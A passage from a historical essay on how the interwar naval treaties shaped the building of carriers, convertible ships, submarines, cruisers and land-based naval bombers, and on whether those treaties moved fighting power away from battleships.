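The treaty's 25 percent limit applies to all cruisers, and a quarter of the American total of 323,500 tons is about 80,900 tons. The U.S. Naval Institute article gives a similar figure, 80,000 tons, but describes it as a share of the 6-inch cruisers, a quarter of which would have been less than 36,000 tons. In practice, the navy was limited by the tonnage it had left to build. According to the article, it had more than 73,000 tons of light cruisers left, enough for seven flight-deck cruisers. At 24 to 36 aircraft each, they would have carried 168 to 252 in total.

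After the conference the General Board reconsidered, and the Secretary of the Navy asked for $20 million for one experimental ship in the fiscal 1932 budget. According to Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, committees in both houses approved a bill for a carrier, a light cruiser, a flight-deck cruiser and four submarines, for about $90.6 million in total, but Congress adjourned without acting on it. The General Board asked for the ships again in April 1931, without success.

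Tangredi attributes the failure to the Depression. Andrade puts more weight on President Hoover, who saw the London Treaty as a step towards disarmament and opposed building up to its limits. After meeting Hoover in September 1931, six days before the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee told reporters, "No wars are on now and no wars are in sight".

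Either explanation would apply to any warship. Congress also failed to authorise the ordinary carrier and the light cruiser in the same bill, so the outcome doesn't show that Congress objected to a hybrid. But the flight-deck cruiser was poor value as a way to get aircraft to sea. Tangredi puts *Ranger*'s cost at about half that of *Lexington*, which would be roughly $20 million. For about the price of one flight-deck cruiser, the navy got a carrier with 75 aircraft, though without the cruiser's nine 6-inch guns.

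By the mid-1930s few naval leaders thought flight-deck cruisers were worth the money. The U.S. Naval Institute article made a new case for them in January 1941, arguing that a fleet with many small decks spread across the ocean would lose fewer aircraft with any one ship. By then the navy had money and no treaty limits, but it still built none. The cruiser hulls it did use for aircraft during the war became light carriers, without the cruiser's main guns. This suggests that much of the hybrid's earlier appeal came from how the treaties would classify it.

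The treaties also allowed navies to launch floatplanes by catapult from battleships and cruisers. Moffett wanted at least four on each ship and six on the largest, including fighters and bombers, but the navy gave many ships two scouts. Floatplanes helped the fleet find targets and direct its guns, but they added little striking power because they could not fight carrier aircraft on equal terms.

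### Article XIV and Japan's convertible ships

The negotiators of 1922 knew that a navy could convert merchant ships in wartime. When Katō accepted the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers, he suggested that the conference also consider large merchant ships to make the limits effective. Reporters in Washington expected France to ask for a definition of a merchant ship that would stop large, fast vessels from becoming cruisers.

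The resulting Article XIV of the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* bans peacetime preparations in merchant ships "for the installation of warlike armaments", except for strengthening decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. The drafters evidently had armed liners in mind. The article does not mention flight decks or hangars, and it does not apply to ships a navy builds for itself.

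Japan's first convertible ships were naval auxiliaries. *Taigei* was a submarine tender, a ship that supplies and repairs submarines. *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki* were designed to be completed as oilers, submarine tenders or carriers. *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* were seaplane tenders. Designers planned all five hulls so that a yard could later replace the upper works with a hangar, lifts and a flight deck.

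The London Treaty exempted an auxiliary from its limits only if, among other conditions, it had no armour plate, was not designed for more than 20 knots and was not "fitted to receive aircraft on board from the air". The conditions on speed, torpedoes and mines covered what the ship was designed for, but the condition on landing aircraft covered only what it was fitted with, so leaving space for a future flight deck broke no rule.

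*Chitose* and *Chiyoda* fitted these conditions less well. They could reach about 29 knots and carried about two dozen seaplanes, while the London Treaty allowed an exempt auxiliary to operate no more than three aircraft. A new ship that did the work of the older seaplane carriers but failed the conditions had to count in a warship category, and at their size these two would probably have counted as cruisers. But the treaty's totals applied to ships completed by the end of 1936, and Japan completed both in 1938.

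The table lists the seven conversions in the order in which Japan laid their keels. Aircraft numbers are approximate.

| Carrier | Begun as | Keel laid | Conversion time | In service as a carrier | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ryūhō* | Submarine tender *Taigei* | April 1933 | About a year | November 1942 | 31 |
| *Chitose* | Seaplane tender | November 1934 | About a year | Around the end of 1943 | 30 |
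| *Shōhō* | Submarine tender *Tsurugizaki* | December 1934 | About a year | Winter of 1941–42 | 30 |
| *Zuihō* | Submarine tender *Takasaki* | June 1935 | About a year | December 1940 | 30 |
| *Chiyoda* | Seaplane tender | December 1936 | About a year | Around the end of 1943 | 30 |
| *Junyō* | Liner *Kashiwara Maru* | March 1939 | About a year and a half | May 1942 | 53 |
| *Hiyō* | Liner *Izumo Maru* | November 1939 | About a year and a half | July 1942 | 53 |

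Japan laid down the five naval auxiliaries while both treaties still bound it, although it laid down *Chiyoda* only about two weeks before they expired. It laid down the two liners more than two years after the treaties expired. The navy paid 60 percent of the liners' cost in return for a double hull, a stronger main deck, more height between decks, extra fuel capacity and space for lifts. These features were clearly preparations for war, and Article XIV might have covered some of them, but it no longer applied to Japan by 1939.

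Even with this preparation, the conversions were not very fast. The three submarine tenders had unreliable diesel engines, which the yards replaced with steam turbines. A bomb also hit *Ryūhō* during its conversion, when American aircraft raided Japan in April 1942. The United States, with far more shipyards, built 120 escort carriers during the war, many of them from civilian ships. Tangredi says some took only ten months from launch to commissioning. The escort carriers averaged about 20 knots, too slow to keep up with a battle fleet, while *Zuihō* could reach 28.

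### Aircraft gained, costs and changes to the rules

When Japan went to war with the United States in December 1941, *Ryūjō* could operate 37 aircraft. *Zuihō* and *Shōhō* together could carry about 60 more, although *Shōhō* was only just joining the fleet. The total of about 97 was smaller than the 120 or so that *Akagi* and *Kaga* had carried when new, and Japan had built those two openly within its allowance. The seven conversions had a combined capacity of about 257 aircraft, but they were never all in service at once, because American aircraft sank *Shōhō* in May 1942, before four of the others had entered service.

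Japan had to rebuild *Ryūjō* repeatedly, and the ship used up treaty tonnage that the navy had expected to keep. The convertible auxiliaries provided no carrier aircraft until a yard had worked on them for about a year, and each conversion took a tender away from the fleet. Until then, they could do useful work as tenders and did not count toward Japan's carrier total. The United States put little more than design work into the flight-deck cruiser and got no aircraft from it.

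Governments also responded to the three kinds of ship at different speeds. The exemption for small carriers lasted eight years from the signing of the Washington Treaty, but the London conference ended it within five months of Japan starting *Ryūjō*. The timing was partly luck. The Washington Treaty provided for a conference on technical developments eight years after it took effect, which would have been August 1931 at the earliest. If governments had waited until then, Japan could have launched *Ryūjō* and started more ships like it under the old definition.

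Governments set a limit on flight-deck cruisers before any navy had built one, because the navy that wanted them asked for permission. They never closed the exemption for ships designed for conversion, which would have required judging, without inspectors, what another navy intended to do with a ship that had a tall hull and empty space.

The treaties help explain why Japan built convertible tenders between 1933 and 1936, since it had committed nearly all of its remaining carrier allowance to two new ships, *Sōryū* and *Hiryū*, and could not openly build more. They do not explain the liners that became *Junyō* and *Hiyō*, which provided about two-fifths of the aircraft capacity Japan gained from the seven conversions. By 1939 Japan could legally have built as many carriers as it could afford, but it still chose to pay for convertible liners.

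## Submarines, cruisers and land-based naval aircraft

From 1922 to 1930, the five navies bound by the Washington Treaty could build as many submarines and cruisers as their governments would pay for. The naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 did not limit land-based aircraft. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Ernest May cites Hedley Bull's argument that limits on battleships stimulated work on other weapons. If Bull was right, the effect should be easiest to see in these classes. Japan and France built large submarine forces between the treaties of 1922 and 1930, but the United States, which had given up the most battleship tonnage, laid down only three submarines in that period.

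### Why the 1922 conference set no total for submarines

Hughes's opening offer allowed the United States and Britain 90,000 tons of submarines each and Japan 54,000. The British first asked to halve these figures. On 22 December 1921, Lord Lee asked the conference to abolish submarines. According to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, Lee argued that the real use of submarines was sinking merchant ships, and he offered to scrap Britain's entire force of about 80,000 tons if the other powers would scrap theirs.

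Lee also pointed out that the American plan allowed submarine fleets to grow. According to Papers Past, he put existing tonnage at 83,500 for the United States, 80,500 for Britain and 32,200 for Japan. The proposed totals would have let Japan add 21,800 tons, about two-thirds of what it had.

No other delegation supported abolition. Albert Sarraut of France called the submarine a defensive weapon for countries with few battleships, and reminded the conference that France had just accepted a low battleship total. The Italian delegate said that five navies could not settle a question that concerned so many others. Japan's delegate said that submarines were cheap and effective for an island nation, and that any weapon could become illegitimate if navies used it without restriction.

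The Americans had considered abolishing submarines before the conference. Captain Schofield, a naval officer, drafted a proposal arguing that abolition would hardly change the navies' relative strength and would save money on anti-submarine ships. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, disagreed because he thought submarines would be most valuable against Britain and Japan. At the conference, the American delegation's advisers argued that submarines could delay an attack on the Pacific islands until the main fleet arrived.

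Hughes ended the debate on abolishing submarines on 24 December. The United States then proposed a limit of 60,000 tons each for itself and Britain, while the other three navies would keep their existing tonnage. The table shows both American proposals in tons, taken from Hansard's *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage*, beside the limits governments accepted in 1930.

| Navy | Built and building, February 1922 | First proposal | Second proposal | Limit from 1930 |
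|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94,600 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 52,700 |
| Britain | 80,476 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 52,700 |
| Japan | 32,219 | 54,000 | 31,452 | 52,700 |
| France | 30,873 | 31,500 | 31,391 | None |
| Italy | 20,257 | 31,500 | 21,000 | None |

France wanted 90,000 tons of submarines, about three times what it had. On 26 December its Supreme Council of National Defence fixed this as a minimum, along with 330,000 tons of other light warships. In his chapter on France in Goldstein and Maurer, Joel Blatt describes the finance minister asking whether the navy really intended to build so much. The naval staff had chosen totals high enough that Italy could not afford to match them. A French promise to stay below 90,000 tons would therefore have done very little to limit France's submarine building.

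Balfour, who led the British delegation, asked which country France expected to fight with such a fleet. He declared Britain would build whatever auxiliary warships it thought fit, according to a report in Papers Past. The conference gave up on setting totals for submarines, destroyers and cruisers.

The French refusal explains the lack of a limit on total submarine tonnage better than it explains the lack of one for cruisers. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) shows that Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, objected to cruiser ratios the day after Hughes's speech. Beatty argued that Britain's needs depended on its trade routes and colonies, whatever other navies built. France's refusal to limit light ships therefore left Britain with the freedom it had already asked for. Most navies also had more small wartime ships than they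 could easily man, so few people saw a race to prevent.

### The treaty on submarine warfare

The delegates failed to limit the number of submarines but agreed on rules for using them. Elihu Root, an American delegate, drafted what became a separate treaty. It required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking the ship, and an officer who broke the rules could be tried as if for piracy. The signatories also agreed not to use submarines against merchant shipping in wars with one another.

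This treaty needed ratification by all five powers and never came into force. According to Blatt, the French delegation approved it, but the government never presented it to Parliament. Blatt's account is more accurate than that of Douglas, who writes in a survey for the Naval Submarine League that France refused to sign.

The London Treaty of 1930 revived the rule that a submarine had to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking the ship. Under the treaty text on NavWeaps, lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless land or another ship was near enough to make them safe. The rule did not limit how many submarines a navy had, but a submarine that followed it had to surface and wait beside its target, losing most of the protection it got from being hard to see.

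### What navies built without a submarine total

France was planning a light fleet before the Washington Treaty. By September 1920 the naval staff had concluded that France did not urgently need more battleships, since it already had a lead of about 25 percent over Italy. The staff wanted cruisers, destroyers and submarines to control the western Mediterranean, so that troops from North Africa could reach France in a war. Gustave de Kerguézec, a member of parliament who thought battleships were obsolete, worked to add more submarines to the naval bills.

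The navy minister said at the council meeting in December 1921 that he would not spend "one centime" on the battleship tonnage that France had received at Washington. By Blatt's figures, the navy's programmes from 1924 to 1930 came to nearly 235,000 tons and included no battleships, although the treaty let France start building one from 1927. The navy laid down more than fifty submarines in the 1920s. The battleship limit can't have forced this choice, because France was not using the battleship tonnage it had. The treaty did make the choice safer by stopping the larger navies from increasing their lead while France spent its money on light ships.

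Britain laid down 19 submarines between the two treaties, most of them with the range for a war in the Far East. They were replacements for small wartime boats, and Britain would have preferred that no navy have submarines. The United States laid down three, *Argonaut*, *Narwhal* and *Nautilus*, which were very large because they had to cross the Pacific. It already had the most submarine tonnage in 1922, and Congress was in no hurry to pay for more.

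Britain and the United States gave up more battleship tonnage than Japan did, but they did not build the most submarines. Their governments mainly kept the savings instead of spending them on submarines. Britain had cut naval spending from £334 million in 1918–19 to about £84 million in 1920–21, before the conference met.

Japan invested in submarines, which it was building for a particular battle. It began about two dozen large ones between the Washington and London treaties, and by the London conference of 1930 its submarine force had grown from 32,000 tons to about 78,000.

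### Japan's plan to wear down the American fleet

Japanese planners expected that in a war the American battle fleet would cross the Pacific to relieve or recapture the Philippines. They reckoned that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50 percent stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70 percent of American strength, the American margin would be 43 percent, which was not quite enough. At 60 percent the margin would be 67 percent, which is why the Japanese navy cared so much about the difference between the two ratios. Hall quotes a Japanese naval paper of November 1921 that called the 10:7 ratio "absolutely necessary", although it also said that a failed conference would be worse.

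Under the treaty's final totals, the United States would have fifteen capital ships and Japan nine. Japan would need to sink two before the main battle to bring the American margin below 50 percent, or six to make the fleets equal. The navy gave much of this work to submarines, and the plan had several stages:

1. Submarines would wait off Hawaii and the American west coast and report when the fleet sailed.
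2. They would follow it across the ocean, attack, move ahead of it and attack again.
3. As the fleet came closer to Japan, cruisers and destroyers would attack at night with torpedoes.
4. The Japanese battleships would then fight the weakened fleet in waters near their own bases.

The second stage needed submarines with unusual speed and range. Hall puts the speed of a typical battleship in 1918 at about 21 knots. The British L class, a common submarine of the period, could reach only 10.5 knots under water and stay down for no more than twelve hours. To get ahead of a fleet, a submarine had to travel on the surface, out of sight, and faster than the battleships. Japan therefore built one type that could cross the Pacific and return without refuelling, and another that could reach 20 knots or more on the surface. Neither type could easily stay on the surface near a fleet that had its own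 aircraft, and Japanese exercises in the late 1930s showed how hard it was to keep contact with a fleet and attack it repeatedly.

The battleship limit affected Japan's submarine programme more than any other country's. Geography and money explain why Japan wanted a way to weaken a stronger fleet as it crossed the Pacific. Its navy had planned since before the First World War to wait for the American fleet in the western Pacific. Without the treaty, Japan would still have been outnumbered, probably more heavily, because American industry could build far more ships. The treaty fixed Japan's shortage of battleships at a known number and prevented Japan from building more to make up the difference. It also cancelled most of Japan's planned battleships, which would have taken much of the money that later went to submarines.

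### The submarine limits of 1930 and 1935

The London Treaty of 1930 limited the three largest navies to 52,700 tons of submarines each. It also limited each submarine in all five navies to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns, but allowed each navy three larger boats. The United States had exactly three boats that needed this exception. The treaty also let France keep *Surcouf*, a 2,880-ton submarine it had already launched, with 8-inch guns like those of a heavy cruiser.

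The treaty measured a submarine's displacement on the surface and, as with other warships, left out its fuel.

The 1921 proposal would have given Japan three-fifths of the American submarine tonnage, and the treaty now gave it equality. Its naval staff was still angry, because it had asked to keep its 78,000 tons and had to give up about a third. The attrition plan required enough boats to watch distant harbours and attack a fleet several times, and parity with the United States did not make up for the lost tonnage. The treaty allowed Japan to begin up to 19,200 tons of replacements early, with at most 12,000 tons finished by the end of 1936.

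The American government had meanwhile come to support abolishing submarines. Douglas, writing for the Naval Submarine League, thinks one reason was that Japan had replaced Britain as the main threat. In 1921 American officers had valued submarines partly as a weapon against the British fleet, but by 1930 they worried about Japanese submarines attacking their own fleet.

Germany was outside these treaties. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it to have any submarines, but by 1935 it was openly rearming. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935*, talks in London began on 4 June, and the two governments exchanged notes two weeks later. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) sets out three percentages:

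- Germany's whole fleet could have up to 35 percent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies.
- Its submarines could reach 45 percent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage.
- It could go up to 100 percent in submarines if it decided that circumstances required this, after giving notice and holding a "friendly discussion".

Forty-five percent of the Commonwealth's 1930 submarine limit of 52,700 tons was about 23,700 tons. Extra submarines still counted toward the 35 percent limit for the whole fleet, so Germany had to give up some surface tonnage to build them. But Germany could increase its share to 100 percent after discussing it with Britain, which had no power to refuse. Germany had already begun building submarines before the agreement made them legal, and it commissioned the first new one on 29 June, eleven days after the exchange of notes.

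### How the treaty cruiser became the standard design

At the end of the First World War, most cruisers displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. The main exception was Britain's *Hawkins* class, designed during the war, at 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns. The 1922 limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns was just high enough to keep these ships legal, and it allowed cruisers about twice the size of an ordinary one.

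Within a few years all five navies were building cruisers to the treaty limit. According to Hall, an 8-inch gun fired a 250-pound shell more than 14 miles, while a 6-inch gun fired a shell of about 100 pounds ten miles. A navy that built a smaller cruiser had to expect it to meet rivals built to the limit. The treaty did not cap the total for cruisers, so building the largest ones reduced how many a navy could have only because they cost more.

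According to Hall, by the end of 1926 the British Empire was building eleven of these ships and had authorised two more, the United States was building two and had authorised six, and Japan was building six and had planned four. The Japanese figure apparently includes two ships well below 10,000 tons. The next table gives the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns that each navy had laid down by the time the London Treaty was signed in April 1930. The British figures include two Australian ships.

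| Navy | Laid down by April 1930 | Of these, nominally 10,000 tons | Most allowed from 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Britain and Dominions | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Japan | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| France | 6 | 6 | No limit |
| Italy | 5 | 5 | No limit |

The total is 48 ships in eight years. Under the 1930 limits, Britain and Japan could not exceed the number they already had, while the United States could build eight more.

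Not all 48 were a result of the battleship limit. The United States had built no cruisers during the war and had few modern ones, and Britain had to replace worn-out ships on its trade routes, so both needed new ships anyway. American officers also said their navy needed large cruisers because it had few overseas bases. Hall is unconvinced, since Britain had operated 3,000-ton cruisers over very long distances. But Britain had many more places to refuel them.

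The treaty influenced the design of cruisers more than their number. Hall describes larger cruisers as already "growing towards" battleships before 1922, because each navy wanted to outgun the next. The treaty's limit may have kept some cruisers from passing 10,000 tons by 1930, but it also led navies that might have been content with 6,000 or 7,000 tons to build straight to the maximum.

### The failed Geneva conference of 1927

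President Coolidge wanted to avoid paying for a cruiser race. His budget for 1927 omitted money for three of the eight cruisers Congress had authorised in 1924, but Congress restored it. When supporters of a larger navy tried to authorise ten more, he invited the other four Washington powers to a conference on the ships the 1922 treaty had left out.

The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August 1927. France and Italy refused to take part. Both said they would not limit all their warships without an agreement on armies and air forces, and Italy also wanted a promise of equality with France.

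Britain said it needed at least 45 cruisers to protect its trade, besides those that worked with the battle fleet. The Admiralty assumed that twelve of the 45 would be refuelling or under repair at any time, which left 33 for 80,000 miles of trade routes, or about one for every 2,500 miles. To afford so many, the British wanted most cruisers to be smaller ships with 6-inch guns, with a tight limit on the 8-inch type. The Americans wanted a lower total tonnage, equal for both countries, and the right to use it on large ships with 8-inch guns. This would have given the United States fewer but stronger ships. Britain thought it would then have too few cruisers for its routes if it built large ones to match, or too many that were outgunned if it built small ones.

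Hall doubts the Admiralty's case. Submarines had brought Britain close to starvation in the war, and destroyers and small escorts had defeated them, not cruisers. Douglas suggests that the British demand was partly a response to French submarines, which American officers overlooked. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the Admiralty's calculations, which spread cruisers along the shipping routes to catch surface raiders. Britain's fear for its merchant shipping was reasonable, but cruisers were poorly suited to fighting the submarines France was then building.

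The conference ended without an agreement. In February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more cruisers in the same act that authorised the carrier *Ranger*.

The London Treaty settled the dispute a year later by dividing cruisers into heavy and light according to their guns. It allowed the United States to build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers, which were about 10,000 tons each. The negotiators therefore treated a ton of heavy cruiser as worth about one and a half tons of light cruiser.

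Japan had already reached its limit of twelve heavy cruisers, so it designed the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest caliber the treaty allowed on a light cruiser. The designers made the ships strong enough to take 8-inch guns later, and the navy fitted these in 1939 and 1940, after the treaty had expired. The United States responded with large light cruisers of about 10,000 tons and fifteen 6-inch guns. The *Mogami* class is better evidence than the cruisers of the 1920s that a treaty can shift effort from one type of ship to another, because Japan wanted more heavy cruisers and built the closest thing the rules allowed.

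### Japan's land-based naval bombers

The 1930 limits also led the Japanese navy to look for weapons that no naval treaty restricted. In return for accepting the London Treaty, the navy got money for a building programme that included a large expansion of its air force. Yamamoto Isoroku, who had been a naval adviser at the London conference, then took charge of the technical side of naval aviation. He pressed for a land-based bomber with enough range to attack a fleet at sea.

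Mitsubishi responded with the G3M, a twin-engined aircraft that could carry a torpedo or bombs. It first flew in July 1935 and entered service the next year. In August 1937, G3Ms crossed the East China Sea from Taiwan and Japan to bomb Chinese cities. Its longer-range successor, the G4M, first flew in 1939.

These aircraft fitted the plan to weaken the American fleet on its way across the Pacific. Japan governed the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands, which lie between Hawaii and the Philippines, under a League of Nations mandate. Bombers based there could search a wide area for the fleet and attack it well before the battleships met. Unlike submarines, they were also much faster than any ship and could attack again within a day or two. However, they depended on airfields, and the mandate forbade Japan to build military bases on the islands, though this ban did not limit how many aircraft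 Japan could have.

Governments had several chances to extend limits to aircraft. The American drafters dismissed the idea in 1921 because of the overlap with commercial aviation. When a League of Nations commission began preparing a general disarmament conference in 1926, the continental European powers wanted to treat land, sea and air weapons together. Britain, the United States and Japan preferred to deal with navies first and leave air forces to regional agreements. Separating the naval talks made a treaty easier to negotiate but left out land-based bombers, even those a navy owned and meant to use against ships. Hall concludes that the system broke down partly because it was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive".

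Japan would probably have had long-range bombers without the treaties. The prototype of the American B-17 also first flew in July 1935, and Boeing had built it at its own expense to compete for a US Army order. By then, engines and all-metal airframes had improved enough for several countries to build such aircraft. Japan was unusual in that its navy owned them and trained their crews to attack ships with torpedoes. The Royal Air Force controlled Britain's land-based bombers and the US Army had most of America's, while the US Navy relied on flying boats for long-range patrols. The London Treaty gave the Japanese navy a stronger reason to pay for land-based bombers, and a long chain of islands gave it somewhere to use them.

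## How much fighting power moved, and whether the treaties moved it

Between the signing of the Washington Treaty and the end of 1936, the five navies laid down fewer than ten battleships and hundreds of other warships. Those numbers show where the effort went, but a navy can spend heavily on a weapon that does little. Japan built its submarines to wear down the American battle fleet, yet in nearly four years of war they sank no American battleships and only three carriers, one already crippled by aircraft. To measure how much fighting power moved, we have to look at what the ships and aircraft did in exercises and then in the war.

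### The American exercises of 1929 and 1932

In January 1929 the American navy held an exercise in which one fleet attacked the Panama Canal and another defended it. The carrier *Saratoga* left the attacking fleet's slow battleships, swept wide to the south with one cruiser, approached overnight and launched about 70 aircraft before dawn. The umpires ruled that the aircraft had put the canal's locks out of action, and that the defenders had sunk *Saratoga* later the same day.

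Tangredi credits the attack's success to the ship's speed and size. *Langley*, the navy's only carrier before 1927, was far too slow to make the run. Tangredi argues that the navy's leaders learned from the exercises of the late 1920s that a few large carriers were better than many small ones.

In February 1932, *Lexington* and *Saratoga* simulated a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor at dawn on a Sunday. Tangredi thinks this exercise is less well known than the Panama attack because it seems so disturbing in light of what happened at Pearl Harbor nine years later.

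Both exercises showed that a fast carrier could reach a well-defended target without being stopped. They could not show how much damage real bombs would have done, because the umpires assigned damage by rule. The biplanes of the time carried light loads over short distances. The ruling against *Saratoga* also reflected a real danger, because a carrier that had launched its aircraft had little other protection.

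The navy's spending priorities changed less than its tactics. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, wrote in 1991 that the General Board kept asking for carriers after 1922 but ranked them last among its requests, with battleship modernisation first. The exercises helped settle what kind of carrier the navy wanted, but most of its senior officers still expected battleships to decide a war.

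### What sank ships in the war

The table compares what different weapons sank. The first row counts the battleships and battlecruisers that the United States, Britain and Japan lost for good between 1939 and 1945. The other two rows show the Japanese warships and merchant ships that American forces sank, in millions of tons, according to a joint US Army-Navy committee that assessed the losses after the war. Those two rows can't be added because warship tons measure weight and merchant tons measure internal volume.

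| | Carrier aircraft | Submarines | Surface ships | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships lost by the three navies | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Japanese warships, million tons | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Japanese merchant ships, million tons | 1.39 | 4.78 | 0.04 | 1.70 |

Carrier aircraft sank seven capital ships, more than any other weapon did, but five of the seven were in harbour. *Arizona* and *Oklahoma* were at Pearl Harbor, and three Japanese ships were near Kure in July 1945 with almost no fuel. The other two, *Musashi* and *Yamato*, sank at sea. They were the largest battleships ever built, and each sank only after attacks by more than two hundred aircraft.

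Land-based bombers sank two of the four capital ships under "other causes", the British *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*. Fewer than a hundred Japanese G3Ms and G4Ms sank them off Malaya in about two hours on 10 December 1941. The Japanese navy had developed the older type, the G3M, while the treaties limited its ships. The other two losses were *Hiei*, which American ships crippled and aircraft then finished off, and *Mutsu*, which blew up at anchor.

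Carriers that navies had built within their treaty allowances did much of the fighting in 1942. At Midway that June, the two sides' battleships did not fire at each other. Japan lost four carriers there, *Akagi*, *Kaga*, *Sōryū* and *Hiryū*, all of which came out of its carrier allowance of 81,000 tons. Two of the three American carriers, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, came out of the American allowance of 135,000 tons, and the third, *Hornet*, repeated their design.

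After 1942 most of the carriers were new. By Tangredi's count, Japan and the United States each entered the war with eight carriers, and during it Japan built 21 more and the United States 146. He describes all eight American carriers as fleet carriers, but one was a small escort carrier. Of the 146 built during the war, 120 were also escort carriers, which leaves 26 that were fast enough to sail with the battle fleet. Over the same years the American navy put eight new battleships into service. A U.S. Naval Institute article of January 1946 lists 15 battleships and six carriers in the pre-war American fleet and describes an "enormous change" in the make-up of naval power.

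Submarines did most of their damage to trade. American submarines sank about 60 percent of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost to American forces, and Japan depended on those ships for oil, food and raw materials. But the United States laid down only three submarines between 1922 and 1930, when no treaty limited their number. Most of the submarines that sank Japan's merchant ships were built from 1940 onwards, so they did not result from the early lack of a treaty limit.

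### What battleships could still do

Battleships kept several jobs that aircraft of the period did badly, especially at night. In November 1942 the new American battleship *Washington* sank the Japanese battleship *Kirishima* at night off Guadalcanal. In October 1944 six old American battleships, five of which had survived the attack on Pearl Harbor, helped destroy a Japanese force that tried to pass through the Surigao Strait before dawn. Battleships also bombarded beaches before landings, including those in Normandy, and their anti-aircraft guns protected the carriers they sailed with.

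A battleship that got within gun range of a carrier was very dangerous to it. In June 1940 two German battleships sank *Glorious*, one of the converted British carriers, off Norway. In October 1944 *Yamato* fired on American escort carriers and destroyers near the island of Samar, although Hoffman writes that it never fired on an Allied warship. The Americans drove off the Japanese force but lost two escort carriers, two destroyers and a destroyer escort. Gunfire sank one of the carriers and a suicide aircraft sank the other, *St. Lo*, though Tangredi attributes both losses to gunfire.

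Battleship tonnage was therefore still worth having in 1944, and a treaty that limited it did limit fighting power. But a fleet could no longer use its battleships safely in daylight without control of the air, which only aircraft could provide. In 1921 Amery had called the capital ship the "kernel and pivot" of naval warfare. Twenty years later that description fitted the carrier in the Pacific, while in the Atlantic the central contest was between submarines and the ships and aircraft that hunted them.

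### The argument that the treaties caused the move

Hedley Bull was a political scientist who studied the naval treaties for lessons about nuclear weapons. Ernest May, summarizing Bull's argument in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, says that the battleship limits stimulated other weapons, "particularly aircraft carriers and submarines". In a note in *The Urge to Compete* (1974), the strategist Colin Gray quotes the 1971 version of Bull's paper as saying that the treaty "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines". That sentence does not mention carriers, but May cites a version published in 1973, and Bull may have discussed carriers elsewhere in either version.

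The difference matters because the treaty set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so competition could move into them as Bull described. It did limit total carrier tonnage, so if it encouraged large carriers, it did so by giving navies an allowance to fill and unfinished hulls to convert. The quoted sentence therefore describes the effect of the treaty's gaps better than May's summary does, though it leaves out the large carriers, which mattered most in 1942.

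Bull added that within two years of the treaty every signatory was laying down cruisers of the maximum size. This is too early for the United States, which authorised its first treaty cruisers at the end of 1924 and began building them in 1926. But Bull was right about the trend, since the five navies had laid down 48 cruisers by April 1930.

Evidence of what navies intended is harder to find than counts of ships, and the clearest example comes from Japan. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, Costlow (2022) cites the historian Sadao Asada's finding that the Japanese navy meant its heavy cruisers to be "substitutes" for battleships. He also cites the naval historian Stephen Roskill's conclusion that the conference ensured cruisers would become much larger and more heavily armed. Costlow goes too far when he describes these ships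 as unconstrained by the treaty, because its limits on size and guns made them so alike.

The American navy's reasoning in 1925 points to the treaty's freeze on fortifications rather than its limit on battleships. Admiral Edward Eberle, then chief of naval operations, wanted to make up for the loss of forward bases in the Pacific that resulted from the freeze. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the treaties, he recommended modernising the battleships, developing submarines with longer range, giving more weight to carrier aircraft and building 10,000-ton cruisers. His list includes almost everything that people usually attribute to the battleship limit.

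### Tight budgets and the claim that the treaty was irrelevant

Work on most of the new weapons began before 1922. Britain already had carriers, Japan was building *Hōshō*, and the US Navy's General Board had asked Congress for a carrier in every programme since 1918. Aircraft also improved for reasons unrelated to ships.

Governments had also started cutting their navies before they signed any treaty. Hoffman describes how Congress rejected Wilson's larger programme in 1919, slowed work on the ships of 1916 and voted for a conference on naval disarmament. The British cabinet decided in August 1919 to stop work on the warships then under construction. In Japan, Katō Tomosaburō had devised the plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. But Costlow quotes him saying, when the American invitation arrived, that "there was no chance" of building that fleet and that he wanted to scrap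 the plan.

American spending stayed low long after the treaty. Hoffman puts it at about one-sixth of its 1918 level in the 1920s, though comparing it with a war year exaggerates the fall. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines. Henry Stimson, who negotiated the London Treaty of 1930 for the United States, later wrote that Congress and the President, not the treaty, had prevented the navy from building ships. Even in 1936, according to Arms Control Wonk, American plans did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942.

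Bruce Berkowitz, who wrote *Calculated Risks* (1987), a critical study of arms control, draws the strongest conclusion from facts like these. He argues that domestic politics had already ruled out heavy spending on battleships, so the navies would have stopped building them even without an agreement, and the Washington Treaty may have been "irrelevant".

John Maurer answers him in his own chapter of Goldstein and Maurer. He argues that an agreement was "far from inevitable" and gives several reasons:

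- Lloyd George, the British prime minister, had tried twice in 1919 to get a naval agreement with the United States and failed both times.
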